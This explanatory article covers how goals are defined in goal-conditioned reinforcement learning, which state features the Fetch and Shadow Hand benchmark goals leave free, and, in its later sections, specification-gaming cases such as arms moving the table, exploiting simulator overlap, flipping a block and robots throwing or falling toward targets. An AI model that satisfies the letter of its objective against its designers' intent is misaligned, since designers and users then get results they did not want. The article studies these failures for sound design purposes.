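# Which state features define a goal in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

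## How a goal is defined in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach many different goals, and the agent receives the current goal as an input. For example, a user may ask a robot arm to bring a cube to a certain point on a table, and give that point as three coordinates. After each movement of the arm, a program reads the cube's coordinates, computes its distance from the goal, and counts the task as done if that distance is small enough. The program checks nothing else, so it records a success even if the cube has landed on a different face, the gripper is resting on top of it, or a nearby glass has fallen off the table.

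A designer chose those three numbers from all the ones that describe the scene. The choice affects training as well as the final check, because most of what the agent learns from comes from the same three numbers.

### The goal as a second input

The state s is the full description of the scene at one moment. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm whose state consists of the angles and velocities of all its joints and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. Each of these measured quantities is a state feature. An action a is one command to the arm, the policy π is the rule that picks an action from the state, and an episode is one run from a starting state to a cut-off. After every action the agent receives a single number, the reward. The return is the sum of future rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 and so on, where a discount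 factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Many algorithms do this by learning a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

An ordinary policy π(s) has one task, defined by the reward. A goal-conditioned policy π(s, g) takes the goal g as a second input, fixed for the whole episode, and the Q-function becomes Q(s, a, g). The arm can then bring the cube to any point a user names without retraining for each one. Training on varied goals seems to help even when only one goal matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that learning with their method was faster when the goal changed between episodes than when it stayed the same.

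### The success test and the goal projection

Andrychowicz and colleagues define a success test f_g(s) for every goal g, which returns 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. They also assume a goal projection m, a function that takes a full state s and returns a goal that s satisfies, so f_g(s) = 1 whenever g = m(s).

For the cube, m(s) is the cube's position, and f_g(s) = 1 when the distance between g and m(s) is at most ε. The tolerance ε is the largest distance from the target that still counts as reaching it. The value m(s) is the achieved goal, which is the goal the agent currently satisfies, whether or not the user asked for it. The features that m keeps, here three coordinates, are the goal features. The rest are free features, which can have any value when the goal is reached.

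A success test must also specify when the goal has to be met. Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the object's distance from the target at the end of the episode, whereas *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) counted an episode as a success if the agent entered the goal region at any of its 1,000 steps. In one of that paper's tasks, an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. Two versions of the agent, which differ in how they collect experience, succeeded in 69.0% and 47.7% of episodes. But after first reaching the target, the more successful version kept the cylinder there for only 39% of the remaining steps, compared with 66% for the other. Testing only the last step could well have reversed their ranking.

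The projection also limits which goals a user can specify. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (Jain and Ravanbakhsh, 2024) defines the goal space as the set of values the projection can return. If m returns only the cube's position, a user who wants the red face up cannot specify that, because the policy's goal input does not include orientation.

The reward follows directly from the test:

r = −[f_g(s′) = 0]

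The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the state after the action. So the agent gets −1 for each step that ends outside the goal and 0 for each step that ends inside it. A two-valued reward like this is called a sparse reward. Jain and Ravanbakhsh use 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1, but the condition in the bracket is the same.

The sparse reward has only two values, so it gives the agent little information. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried several distance-based rewards, which reward the arm for bringing the object closer to the goal. With these rewards, the agent solved none of their three tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), with or without their own method. They suggest two reasons. Such a reward measures something other than the success condition, and a penalty for moving the box the wrong way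 can teach the agent not to touch it, which they saw in some of their experiments. The sparse reward avoids both problems, but it leaves f_g, and therefore m, as the agent's only description of the task.

### A two-coordinate example

Andrychowicz and colleagues give a simple example of a partial goal. The state is a pair (x, y), and the goal g specifies only the value of x. The projection is m((x, y)) = x, and the test returns 1 exactly when x = g.

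If g = 3 and m returns only x, the states (3, 0), (3, 5) and (3, −400) all pass the test. The goal set is the set of all states that pass for a given goal, which here is the vertical line x = 3. A tolerance of 0.5 widens it to a strip from x = 2.5 to x = 3.5, still unlimited in the y direction. If m instead returned the pair (x, y), the goal set for (3, 0) with no tolerance would contain only that point.

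This difference changes the returns. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 5), moves one unit left, right, up or down per step, and receives undiscounted rewards. For the goal x = 3, it moves right three steps to (3, 5) and receives rewards of −1, −1 and 0, for a return of −2. For the goal (3, 0), the shortest route takes eight steps and the return is −7.

Every state on the line x = 3 earns the same reward, so an agent that maximizes return goes to whichever one it can reach fastest. A user who asked for x = 3 while picturing (3, 0) gets (3, 5), because that point is nearest. If the fastest route to the line ended at y = −400, the policy with the highest return would take it. The same applies to the cube, but there the state has many more dimensions and the goal specifies only three of them.

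### Hindsight relabeling on one failed episode

An agent that never reaches its goal receives a reward of −1 for every action. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), solves this task only up to n = 13, where there are 8,192 possible rows. At n = 40 there are about a trillion, and an untrained agent will practically never reach the target. With hindsight relabeling, DQN solves the task for rows of up to 50 bits.

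Hindsight relabeling replays a recorded episode as if the requested goal had been one that the episode happened to achieve. Suppose the user wants the cube moved from (0, 0, 0) to within 5 cm of (20, 0, 0), with coordinates in centimetres. During a four-step episode, the untrained arm nudges the cube sideways instead of forwards.

| Step | Cube after the step | Reward for the requested goal (20, 0, 0) | Reward under "final", goal (0, 18, 0) | One possible "future" goal, with its reward |
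|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | (0, 12, 0): −1 |
| 2 | (0, 6, 0) | −1 | −1 | (0, 6, 0): 0 |
| 3 | (0, 12, 0) | −1 | −1 | (0, 18, 0): −1 |
| 4 | (0, 18, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 18, 0): 0 |

The algorithm first stores the four transitions, each with its state, action, next state, requested goal and reward of −1. It then applies m to the last state of the episode and gets (0, 18, 0). It copies the four transitions, replaces the requested goal in each copy with this one, and recomputes each reward with the success test for the new goal. The states and actions stay the same. Steps 1 to 3 still earn −1 because the cube is 18, 12 and 6 cm from the new goal, but step 4 now earns 0. The algorithm stores the copies with the originals and trains on both, so it can use the failed episode to learn how to move a cube 18 cm to the side.

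The swap is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the cube responds to them. It requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions that a different policy chose, because an agent actually given (0, 18, 0) might have moved differently.

The "final" rule takes the replacement goal from the last state. Under the "future" rule, the algorithm picks k random states that came after each transition in the same episode and applies m to each state to get k replacement goals. The last column of the table shows one such draw per step, which is enough for two of the four transitions to earn a 0. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabeling on the arm with DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions such as arm movements. DDPG solved none of the three tasks without relabeling and solved them almost perfectly with it. The "future" rule did best throughout,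 with k at 4 or 8, and was the only rule with which DDPG nearly mastered sliding the puck. Above k = 8, performance fell because too small a share of the transitions had their original goals.

### What m does in testing and in training

The projection m is used in both evaluation and training. When someone evaluates the trained arm, the success test compares the output of m with the requested goal. During training, m produces the replacement goals. At k = 4, the agent's memory holds four relabeled copies of every original transition, so four fifths of the transitions it learns from have a goal that m produced and no user requested. A feature that m drops is therefore missing from the evaluation and from every goal in the training data.

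In the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the programming interface of the Gymnasium-Robotics collection of simulated robot tasks, each environment returns an observation, a desired goal and an achieved goal. The function compute_reward takes the achieved goal and the desired goal, but not the full observation, and returns the reward. To relabel a transition, a program calls the function again with a different desired goal. A third argument, info, can carry extra quantities into the reward, but according to the documentation it is meant for information that does not depend on the goal.

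The policy can still observe the features that the goal leaves free. Swaminathan and colleagues give their policy the full physical state, because how the robot should push an object towards a target depends on which side of the object it is on. So the position of the glass on the table may well be among the policy's inputs, even though the reward is the same whether the glass stands or falls.

### From whole states to chosen features

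In the earliest work, a goal specifies every feature of the state. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG learning, an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. It estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to state g if the agent begins with action a. Both s and g are complete states, so m returns the state it receives. A later paper by Kaelbling, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, also describes a forerunner of relabeling. After each step, the algorithm can update its estimates for every possible goal, because what the agent learns about the world from that step does not depend on the goal it was pursuing. Kaelbling reports that, with these updates, DG learning needed an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning when goals kept changing.

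In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced separate value estimates for each goal with a single function V(s, g), such as a neural network, that can generalise to goals not seen in training. Their definition allows goals to be regions of the state space or even arbitrary reward functions. In their experiments, they mostly used single states as goals and set aside the "thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them.

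When a goal covers only part of the state, the designer still commonly chooses that part once, before training starts. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) observes that most benchmarks rely on a mapping that sends many states to one goal. Its standard example is Ant Maze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze and the goal is the (x, y) position of its body. Swaminathan and colleagues likewise give each of nine tasks a "known projection", which defines success and extracts the achieved goals for relabeling. In one task, the four-legged robot must push a block aside to reach its target, and the projection returns only the robot's position, so the block may end up anywhere. In another, the same kind of robot moves a ball, and the projection returns only the ball's position. Their largest state vector holds 268 numbers,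 but none of their goals has more than three.

Some recent work relaxes this arrangement. Matthews and colleagues built a benchmark on the video game Craftax with 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. One state can satisfy several of these goals at once, so a projection that returns a single goal per state does not work, and each goal needs its own condition on what the agent observes. The designers still wrote those conditions by hand. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) goes further by making the projection depend on the request, so the same recorded data can train an agent for many different selections of features, although the right features still have to be chosen for each request.

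If m keeps too few features, the goal set contains states that the user would reject, like the one with the glass on the floor. Keeping too many forces the agent to reproduce details that nobody cares about before it counts as successful. The extreme case is a full-state goal, where the agent must match every feature of some reference state.

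## What the Fetch tasks' goals leave free

A designer can find out what a goal leaves free by listing every state feature and marking whether the success test checks it. The Fetch tasks are convenient for a first attempt because each goal is only three numbers and the documentation lists everything the agent observes.

### Four tasks with the same kind of goal

OpenAI, in *Ingredients for robotics research*, announced eight simulated robot tasks, four for the Fetch arm and four for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robotic hand modelled on a human one. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, define all eight. The Fetch arm has seven joints and a gripper with two fingers, and its tasks are:

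- FetchReach, where the arm moves its gripper to a target point and there is no object.
- FetchPush, where it moves a box to a point on the table with its fingers locked, so it cannot grasp.
- FetchSlide, where it hits a puck across a long, slippery table towards a target beyond its reach.
- FetchPickAndPlace, where it moves a box to a point on the table or in the air above it.

The goal in each task is the x, y and z position of the gripper in FetchReach and of the object in the other three. The reward is sparse, with a tolerance of 5 cm. Each action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close the fingers. The simulator repeats each action for 20 steps of 0.002 seconds, so the agent makes 25 decisions a second.

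By default, an episode lasts 50 decisions, or two seconds, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* documentation. It never ends early, so an agent that brings the block to the target halfway through can still lose reward if the block moves away again.

The definition seems to have stayed the same since 2018. The Farama Foundation's *Reach*, *Push* and *Slide* pages list version 4 as the newest, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics* shows that release 1.3.2 of the package added that version for the whole Fetch family. The package had reached 1.4.2 by January 2026, according to DepScope's *gymnasium-robotics* listing. The recorded changes to the Fetch tasks, which are a new connection to the physics simulator and two corrections to how episodes start, don't affect the goal.

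### What the agent observes and what the test uses

In the three tasks with an object, the agent observes 25 numbers. In order, they are:

- the gripper's position (3 numbers)
- the object's position (3)
- the object's position relative to the gripper (3)
- the displacement of each finger (2)
- the object's rotation (3)
- the object's velocity relative to the gripper (3)
- the object's angular velocity, meaning how fast it is turning (3)
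- the gripper's velocity (3)
- the velocity of each finger (2)

The goal projection m returns only the second group. Each task also has a variant that replaces the sparse reward with the negative distance to the target, but this variant uses the same three numbers, so it leaves the same features free.

The relative position is the object's position minus the gripper's, so the 25 numbers contain 22 separate quantities. Three of these are goal features, leaving 19 that are not.

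The observation doesn't include the table, the arm's joint angles, or whether the gripper is holding the object. A program would have to infer a grasp from the finger positions and the object's position relative to the gripper.

To require that the object be still, a designer would also have to convert the observed velocities. The object's velocity is measured relative to the gripper, so a block carried at a steady speed has a velocity of zero until the program adds the gripper's velocity back in. According to the documentation, the environment also multiplies velocities by the time between decisions, 0.04 seconds, so a speed of 0.5 m/s appears as 0.02.

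### The inventory

The table below sorts each task's features into goal features and free features. It marks a feature as "fixed" where the environment prevents the agent from changing it.

| Feature | FetchReach | FetchPush | FetchSlide | FetchPickAndPlace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object position | no object | goal | goal | goal |
| Object rotation | no object | free | free | free |
| Object velocity | no object | free | free | free |
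| Gripper position | goal | free | free | free |
| Fingers open or closed | fixed | fixed (closed) | fixed (closed) | free |
| Object held or released | no object | fixed (no grasping) | fixed (no grasping) | free |
| Table contact and arm joints | free | free | free | free |

A designer can easily mistake the fixed entries for features that the goal constrains. In FetchPush, the box always ends up ungrasped, but only because the fingers cannot open. If someone unlocked them and kept the same goal, the arm could succeed while still gripping the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the gripper's rotation fixed because none of their tasks needed it, and the four-number action in the 2018 tasks has no component for it either. On a robot that can turn its wrist, the same goals would leave rotation free too.

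A feature can have a constant target and still be part of the goal. In FetchPush, the target height is always 0.42 m, the height of a block resting on the table. Height still matters because the success test uses distance in three dimensions, so a block that had fallen to the floor would fail.

Comparing the inventory with each task's written description shows which parts of the description the goal leaves out. The Farama Foundation describes FetchSlide as hitting a puck so that it "comes to rest on the desired goal", but coming to rest is a condition on velocity, which the goal leaves free. It describes FetchPickAndPlace as picking up a box with the gripper and moving it to a goal above the table, but the test doesn't include how the box got there. The documentation for all four tasks says the robot has to keep the object or gripper at the target indefinitely, but the test covers only one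 moment at a time. These simplifications may all be reasonable for a benchmark, but someone who copies the goal into a real application would need to reconsider each one.

### Different end states with the same reward

Suppose the target in FetchPickAndPlace is on the table at (1.35, 0.75, 0.42), in metres. Here are six states that an episode could end in.

| End state | Block position | Distance from target | Reward |
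|---|---|---|---|
| Block flat on the table, fingers open, gripper well above it | (1.35, 0.75, 0.42) | 0 cm | 0 |
| Block in the same place, still between the fingers | (1.35, 0.75, 0.42) | 0 cm | 0 |
| Block released, on a different face and turned by 30° | (1.38, 0.75, 0.42) | 3 cm | 0 |
| Block hanging from the gripper above the table | (1.35, 0.75, 0.46) | 4 cm | 0 |
| Block sliding past the target at 0.5 m/s | (1.32, 0.78, 0.42) | 4.2 cm | 0 |
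| Block flat on the table, fingers open, gripper well above it | (1.41, 0.75, 0.42) | 6 cm | −1 |

A user who wanted the block put down and let go would accept the first state and perhaps the third, but the first five all receive the same reward. The sixth is as tidy as the first, but it fails because the block is 1 cm outside the tolerance.

An agent in training has no reason to prefer releasing the block to holding it unless the difference affects its later rewards. Opening the fingers might nudge the block away from the target, and keeping them closed carries no penalty, so any preference the agent has may well be for holding on.

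### How much 5 cm allows

A goal feature is also free to take any value within the tolerance. In the 2017 versions of the tasks, which Plappert and colleagues describe as very similar to theirs, the box and the puck were both 5 cm wide, so the 5 cm tolerance is as large as the object's width. If a 5 cm cube sits 4.9 cm to one side of its target, only 2% of it overlaps the space it should occupy, but it still passes the test. The positions that pass form a ball with a radius of 5 cm and about four times the cube's volume.

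This is probably precise enough for a task like clearing a table, but too imprecise for putting a cube into a box with 1 cm to spare on each side, even though the goal has the right features.

A loose tolerance can also give an agent credit for doing nothing. According to its documentation, FetchPush places the block and the target at random in a square 30 cm wide, with the block at least 10 cm from the point under the gripper. The documentation lists no minimum distance between the block and the target. Under these rules, an arm that never moved would succeed in about 7% of episodes, because the block would start within 5 cm of its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by discarding starting states that already satisfied the goal.

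The 2017 paper used larger tolerances in its evaluation, however. It counted an episode as successful if the object ended within 7 cm of the target for pushing and pick-and-place, and within 20 cm for sliding. For sliding, both versions draw targets from a square 60 cm wide. A circle with a radius of 20 cm covers 35% of that area, while one with a radius of 5 cm covers about 2%. A sliding success rate from the 2017 paper is therefore not directly comparable to one measured with the 2018 test, although the goal features are identical.

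### Features that physics constrains

Physics may rule out most values of a free feature once the goal features have their target values. The clearest case is a block that has to stay in the air.

Suppose the target is 30 cm above the table and the block is exactly there. If the gripper lets go, the block falls 0.8 cm by the next decision, 3.1 cm by the second and 7.1 cm by the third, so it passes the success test twice more and then fails. With 30 decisions left in the episode, dropping the block loses 28 points of undiscounted reward compared with holding it. The goal has no feature for "held", but an agent that maximizes its return will keep the block supported if it can, which is why targets in the air can force an arm to grasp.

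The constraint depends on when the test applies. If success requires passing only once, the goal leaves free whether the block is held or released, even for a target in the air, because a block in flight can be anywhere in the ball around the target at a single moment. A block thrown straight up so that it turns around just below the top of the ball stays inside for about 0.29 seconds, which covers at most eight decisions. To pass for longer, the block needs support.

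Physics also leaves open what supports the block. The block could be between the fingers or balanced on top of the closed gripper. In FetchPickAndPlace, only the robot can hold it up, because the scene has no other objects. In a kitchen, the block could rest on a stack of plates.

The 5 cm tolerance weakens the constraint near the table. If the target is h cm above the height of a resting block, a block on the table still passes when its horizontal distance from the target is less than √(25 − h²) cm. This limit is 4 cm for h = 3 and 3 cm for h = 4. The block has to leave the table only when h is 5 cm or more.

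In FetchSlide, the success test does not check the puck's velocity, but the puck must be slow for the agent to collect the reward for long. A puck that crosses the middle of the target region at 1 m/s is inside it for a tenth of a second, or two or three decisions. For the agent to earn a reward of 0 throughout the last second of an episode, the puck must average less than about 10 cm/s during that second. The puck must also be free of the gripper when it arrives, because the target is out of the arm's reach and the fingers cannot grasp.

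Rotation is less constrained. A cube at rest on a flat table lies on one of its six faces, so it can't be tilted, but it can still be turned in any horizontal direction. Its centre is at the same height whichever face it lies on, so its position doesn't show which face is up. Rolling the cube changes the upper face, and Plappert and colleagues report that the learned behaviour in FetchPush is usually a mixture of pushing and rolling.

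With a different object, the same three-number goal could greatly restrict the object's rotation. A bottle 20 cm tall and 6 cm wide has its centre 10 cm above the table when it stands and 3 cm above when it lies on its side. If the target is the centre of the standing bottle, a bottle on its side is at least 7 cm away and fails. For a can 12 cm tall and 6 cm wide, the two heights are 6 cm and 3 cm. That 3 cm difference is within the tolerance, so the can may pass while lying on its side. A designer who changes the object in a task should therefore repeat the inventory, even if m and the tolerance stay the same.

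### Rotation as a goal feature in the Shadow Hand tasks

The goals in the Shadow Hand tasks include features that the Fetch goals leave out. The hand has 24 joints, and in most of the tasks it must turn an object that starts on its palm. Plappert and colleagues define these goals with seven numbers, three for the object's position and four for its rotation. They also provide variants that use only some of these numbers.

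| Task | Rotation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Block, three "Rotate" variants | within 0.1 rad | free |
| Block, "Full" | within 0.1 rad | within 1 cm |
| Egg, "Rotate" | within 0.1 rad | free |
| Egg, "Full" | within 0.1 rad | within 1 cm |
| Pen, "Rotate" | within 0.1 rad, spin about its own axis free | free |
| Pen, "Full" | within 0.1 rad, spin about its own axis free | within 5 cm |

An angle of 0.1 rad is a little under 6°. In the "Rotate" variants, the goal still has seven numbers, but the position does not count towards success. We therefore have to identify the features that matter from the success test rather than from the length of the goal. The "Rotate" definitions also don't require the object to be in the hand, so a dropped block would count as a success if it landed in the target rotation.

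The three "Rotate" variants for the block use different sets of targets. In the easiest, only the rotation around the block's vertical axis varies, while in the hardest, rotation varies around all three axes. As with the constant height in FetchPush, this changes which goals the agent receives but not the test for success.

The designers left rotation about the pen's long axis out of the pen task's goal, probably because a round pen looks and writes the same after it rolls. This makes the goal much easier to satisfy by chance. A random rotation has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being within 0.1 rad of a given target. If only the direction of the pen's axis has to match that closely, the chance is about 1 in 400.

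The same reasoning could apply to the other objects. A plain cube looks identical in 24 different rotations, but the test accepts only the one requested. That is correct if the faces carry different letters, but if they are blank, the agent has to make rotations that make no visible difference. An ordinary egg looks the same after a spin about its long axis, yet its goal covers all three axes. Whether a symmetry counts depends on what the object is for, not just on its shape.

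The hand is almost entirely free in these tasks, because none of its 24 joints appears in the goal. HandReach, the fourth task, has no object, and its goal lists the positions of all five fingertips, which takes 15 numbers. The goal counts as achieved when the mean distance between fingertips and targets is less than 1 cm, so one fingertip can be almost 5 cm off if the other four are exactly right. A designer who needs every finger in place would have to apply the tolerance to each one separately.

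Leaving features free does not necessarily make a task easy to learn. The pen has the loosest goal of the three objects, because its spin is ignored and its position tolerance is five times the block's. Yet Plappert and colleagues could not fully solve the pen task even with hindsight relabeling, because the pen easily falls out of the hand or gets stuck between the fingers. They thought the egg was probably the easiest object, even though its goal is stricter.

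## How agents succeed by pushing, throwing and disturbing the scene

When a goal leaves some state features unspecified, trained agents sometimes succeed in ways the designer did not intend. AI safety researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where an agent satisfies the literal objective without producing the intended result. Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* combines several existing lists of such cases. Many entries are about video games or simulated evolution, but a few involve robots moving objects, and papers on goal-conditioned agents describe other cases.

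### Pushing instead of grasping

A pick-and-place goal does not specify how the box reaches its target, so if the target is on the table, the arm can push the box there and earn the same reward as for carrying it. Andrychowicz and colleagues prevented this in 2017 by putting every target in the air, at a height drawn uniformly between 10 and 45 cm. A box resting on the table is too far from any of these targets to count as a success, even with the 7 cm tolerance they used for evaluation.

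Andrychowicz and colleagues made pushing useless by placing targets in the air, without adding a feature to the goal. The projection m still returned three coordinates. The new targets also made the task harder to learn. They could not train a policy until they recorded one state with the box already in the gripper and started half of the training episodes from it. They later found that training works without this help if some targets are on the table and others in the air. Plappert and colleagues used such a mixture for FetchPickAndPlace in 2018.

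With the mixture, pushing pays again. Let p be the share of targets on the table, and suppose the other targets are spread evenly between 0 and H cm above the height of a resting block. An agent that pushes perfectly reaches every target on the table. It also passes for targets less than 5 cm up, because of the tolerance. Its success rate is

p + (1 − p) × 5/H

Plappert and colleagues do not give the proportions. If half the targets are on the table and H is 45, the rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/45, or about 56%. If every push ends 3 cm to one side of the target, only air targets up to 4 cm high count, and the rate drops to 54%. Under these assumptions, an agent could succeed in more than half of all episodes without picking up the box. An agent that always grasps the box but drops it in 44% of episodes would also score 56%.

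Training with targets in the air also doesn't teach the agent to grasp when the target is on the table, because the policy can learn to grasp for high targets and push for low ones. If a push takes 10 steps and a grasp takes 20, pushing earns 10 more points, so a well-trained agent will push. A user who wants the box lifted because pushing it would scratch the table needs a different remedy.

### Throwing an object through the target

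An agent could also throw the block at a target in the air. Like a fast puck in FetchSlide, a block crossing the middle of the target region at 1 m/s is inside for only two or three of the episode's 50 steps. Three steps inside give a return of −47. An agent that spends 20 steps grasping the block and bringing it to the target, then holds it there for the other 30, gets −20.

Discounting reduces the grasp's advantage over the throw but does not eliminate it. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the grasp has a return of −16.6, compared with −29.4 for a throw that reaches the target after 10 steps.

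Throwing can still give a higher expected return than grasping if the agent is much better at it. Suppose a throw passes through the target with probability q, a grasp works with probability p, and any failure gives a return of −50. The expected returns are then −50 + 3q for throwing and −50 + 30p for grasping, so grasping is better only if p is more than a tenth of q. An agent that always throws accurately but succeeds at only one grasp in twenty would get a higher return on average by throwing.

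If the designer records success as soon as the object touches the goal, a throw and a grasp each count as one success, and the agent that succeeds more often gets the higher score. If the episode also ends then, throwing earns a higher return than grasping (−10 against −20), even when the two are equally reliable. The Fetch tasks avoid this second problem because their episodes always run to full length.

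Throwing is more attractive under any of these rules when the target is on the table, because the block can land and stay there. A block that comes to rest inside the region after 15 steps earns −15, better than the 20-step grasp. Whether a user minds the throwing depends on the block and what else is on the table.

### Moving parts of the scene that should stay still

In FetchPush, the table's position is a free feature, although the designer expects the table to stay still. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, describes an arm trained with hindsight relabeling that brought a block to its target by moving the table. This works because the target is a fixed point in the room and m returns the block's position in the room.

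The evidence for this case is thin. It comes from a one-sentence entry in Krakovna's list, which credits Matthew Rahtz and cites issue 920 in the code repository of OpenAI's Gym, which it attributes to Chopra (2018). The entry gives no success rate and, unlike many others in the list, has no video. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions a robot that moved the table, but he takes the example from Krakovna's list, so this is not a second report. It seems that at least one agent moved the table in an early version of the environment, but we can't tell from the entry how often this happened or whether it still can.

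Measuring the block's position relative to the table would not fully solve the problem, because the arm could hold the block still and slide the table underneath it. The designer would have to check the table's position as well, or fix the table to the floor.

Another entry on the list describes a robot arm whose gripper researchers had deliberately disabled. The arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open. A designer who marks a feature as fixed, such as the locked fingers in FetchPush, should therefore check that the agent cannot change it by force.

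### Using faults in the simulator

Andrychowicz and colleagues report that an agent they trained to push a box to a target learned to exploit their physics simulator, MuJoCo. MuJoCo allows objects in contact to overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. The agent learned to press the box into the table so that this force ejected the box onto the target.

The goal specified only the box's position, so the agent could move it there in any way. The researchers responded by adding a penalty to the reward for every pair of touching objects, proportional to the squared depth of their overlap. An overlap ten times as deep therefore incurs a hundred times the penalty, which discourages hard pressing while hardly affecting ordinary contact. With this penalty, the reward in this task was no longer purely sparse.

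This case is better documented than the one with the table. The people who trained the agent describe both the behaviour and their fix, though they don't say how often the behaviour occurred. Krakovna's list includes a close parallel from simulated evolution, in which soft-bodied creatures sank into the floor between two time steps, before the simulator detected the collision, and gained energy from the force that pushed them out.

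Neither trick would work on a real table or floor. DeepMind argues in an essay that such cases matter anyway, because the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. In the pushing task, the designers assumed that objects were solid, but the simulator did not fully enforce this. A real robot's designer may also make false assumptions, such as that the table is too heavy to move.

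Running a policy on a real robot can show whether it depends on a simulator fault. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested their pick-and-place policy this way. It succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in the observed positions. They report no such test for pushing, the task in which the agent had exploited the overlap.

### Reaching a position by falling towards it

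Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals, using neural networks of different depths. The agent's score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near the goal. A simulated humanoid can therefore score well with different ways of moving and, within limits, different postures on arrival.

With networks of four layers, the humanoid either fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 layers, it learned to walk upright to the goal. Wang and colleagues also placed the humanoid in a U-shaped maze with a wall between it and the target. With 64 layers, it struggled to get around the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, it learned to get over the wall, sometimes by folding forward and launching itself across, and sometimes by sitting on top and wriggling over.

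With better learning, the robot walked to the goal instead of falling towards it, but it also began climbing over the wall, another unintended behaviour. Walking probably replaced falling because it keeps the robot near the goal for more of the episode, and a fall covers only a short distance. But the score does not reward going around the wall more than climbing it. Wang and colleagues present the climbing as a new capability, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but the designer of a warehouse robot would probably consider it a fault.

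Krakovna's list includes an older example similar to the falling humanoid. In Karl Sims's 1994 evolution experiments, creatures selected for speed grew very tall and fell over, which made them move fast briefly.

### Measuring the wrong part of an object

In the cases so far, the user cared about the goal feature itself. Sometimes, though, the designer measures a feature that usually, but not always, accompanies the intended result. DeepMind (2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to turn the block upside down instead of lifting it.

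Turning the red block over worked because the goal specified only the height of its bottom face. If both blocks have height h, stacking the red block on the blue one raises that face to h. Turning the red block over on the table does the same, because the face is then on top. Even a perfectly precise height measurement cannot distinguish the two results. The block's rotation or its position relative to the blue block would have distinguished them, but the goal did not constrain either.

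The stacking task was not goal-conditioned, and its reward was more complicated than a sparse one. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite it as an example of how much engineering such rewards take. The designers had to weight five terms carefully, and one badly chosen measurement was enough to spoil the result.

Two other entries on Krakovna's list follow the same pattern. In one, an experimenter bred creatures for jumping and scored them on the height of whichever body part had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long pole and flipped over. In the other, a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on its back without dropping it. The robot let the ball fall into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor with the ball stuck there.

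### What determines which outcome the agent picks

Thousands of final states may satisfy a goal, but a trained agent tends to produce only a few of them. One reason is that the agent is penalised for each step it spends outside the goal, which favours pushing over grasping when the target is on the table, and holding over throwing when the target is in the air.

The agent also has to discover a behaviour before it can learn it. In the 2017 experiments, the arm took a completely random action 20% of the time and otherwise added a little noise to its policy's action. A random movement can easily nudge a box sideways, but to grasp the box, the arm has to lower its open fingers around it, close them and then lift. Training with only targets in the air was difficult until some episodes started with the box already in the gripper, which suggests that the arm rarely completed this sequence by chance.

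Wang and colleagues separated the effect of exploration from that of a better network. One network collected all the experience, and a deep network and a shallow one both learned from it. When the collecting network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collecting network was shallow, it explored less widely and both learners did poorly, because even the deep learner could not make up for the missing experience.

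Simulator faults let agents do things that would be impossible in the real world, and some of these are quick to carry out and easy to find. Pressing down on a box, for example, is hardly more complicated than pushing it.

The form of the reward also matters. Plappert and colleagues suggest that a distance-based reward can bias the agent towards direct strategies. For example, a robotic hand may do better by getting a good grip on an object before turning it, but the distance-based reward encourages it to start turning at once. A sparse reward favours one successful movement over another only if it takes less time.

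If two outcomes are equally quick and reliable, the agent earns the same reward on average for either. Which one it learns to produce then depends on chance during training, such as which it found first, so a second training run may produce a different result.

### Whether omitted features must get worse

A theorem seems to imply the stronger claim that an agent will drive every omitted feature to its worst value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a user who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. If the agent keeps increasing its reward and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value.

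The proof assumes that the reward always rises when a rewarded attribute rises. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and gain reward. The final state must therefore have every omitted attribute at its minimum.

A simulated pancake robot on Krakovna's list earned more reward the longer the pancake stayed off the ground, so it learned to throw the pancake as high as it could.

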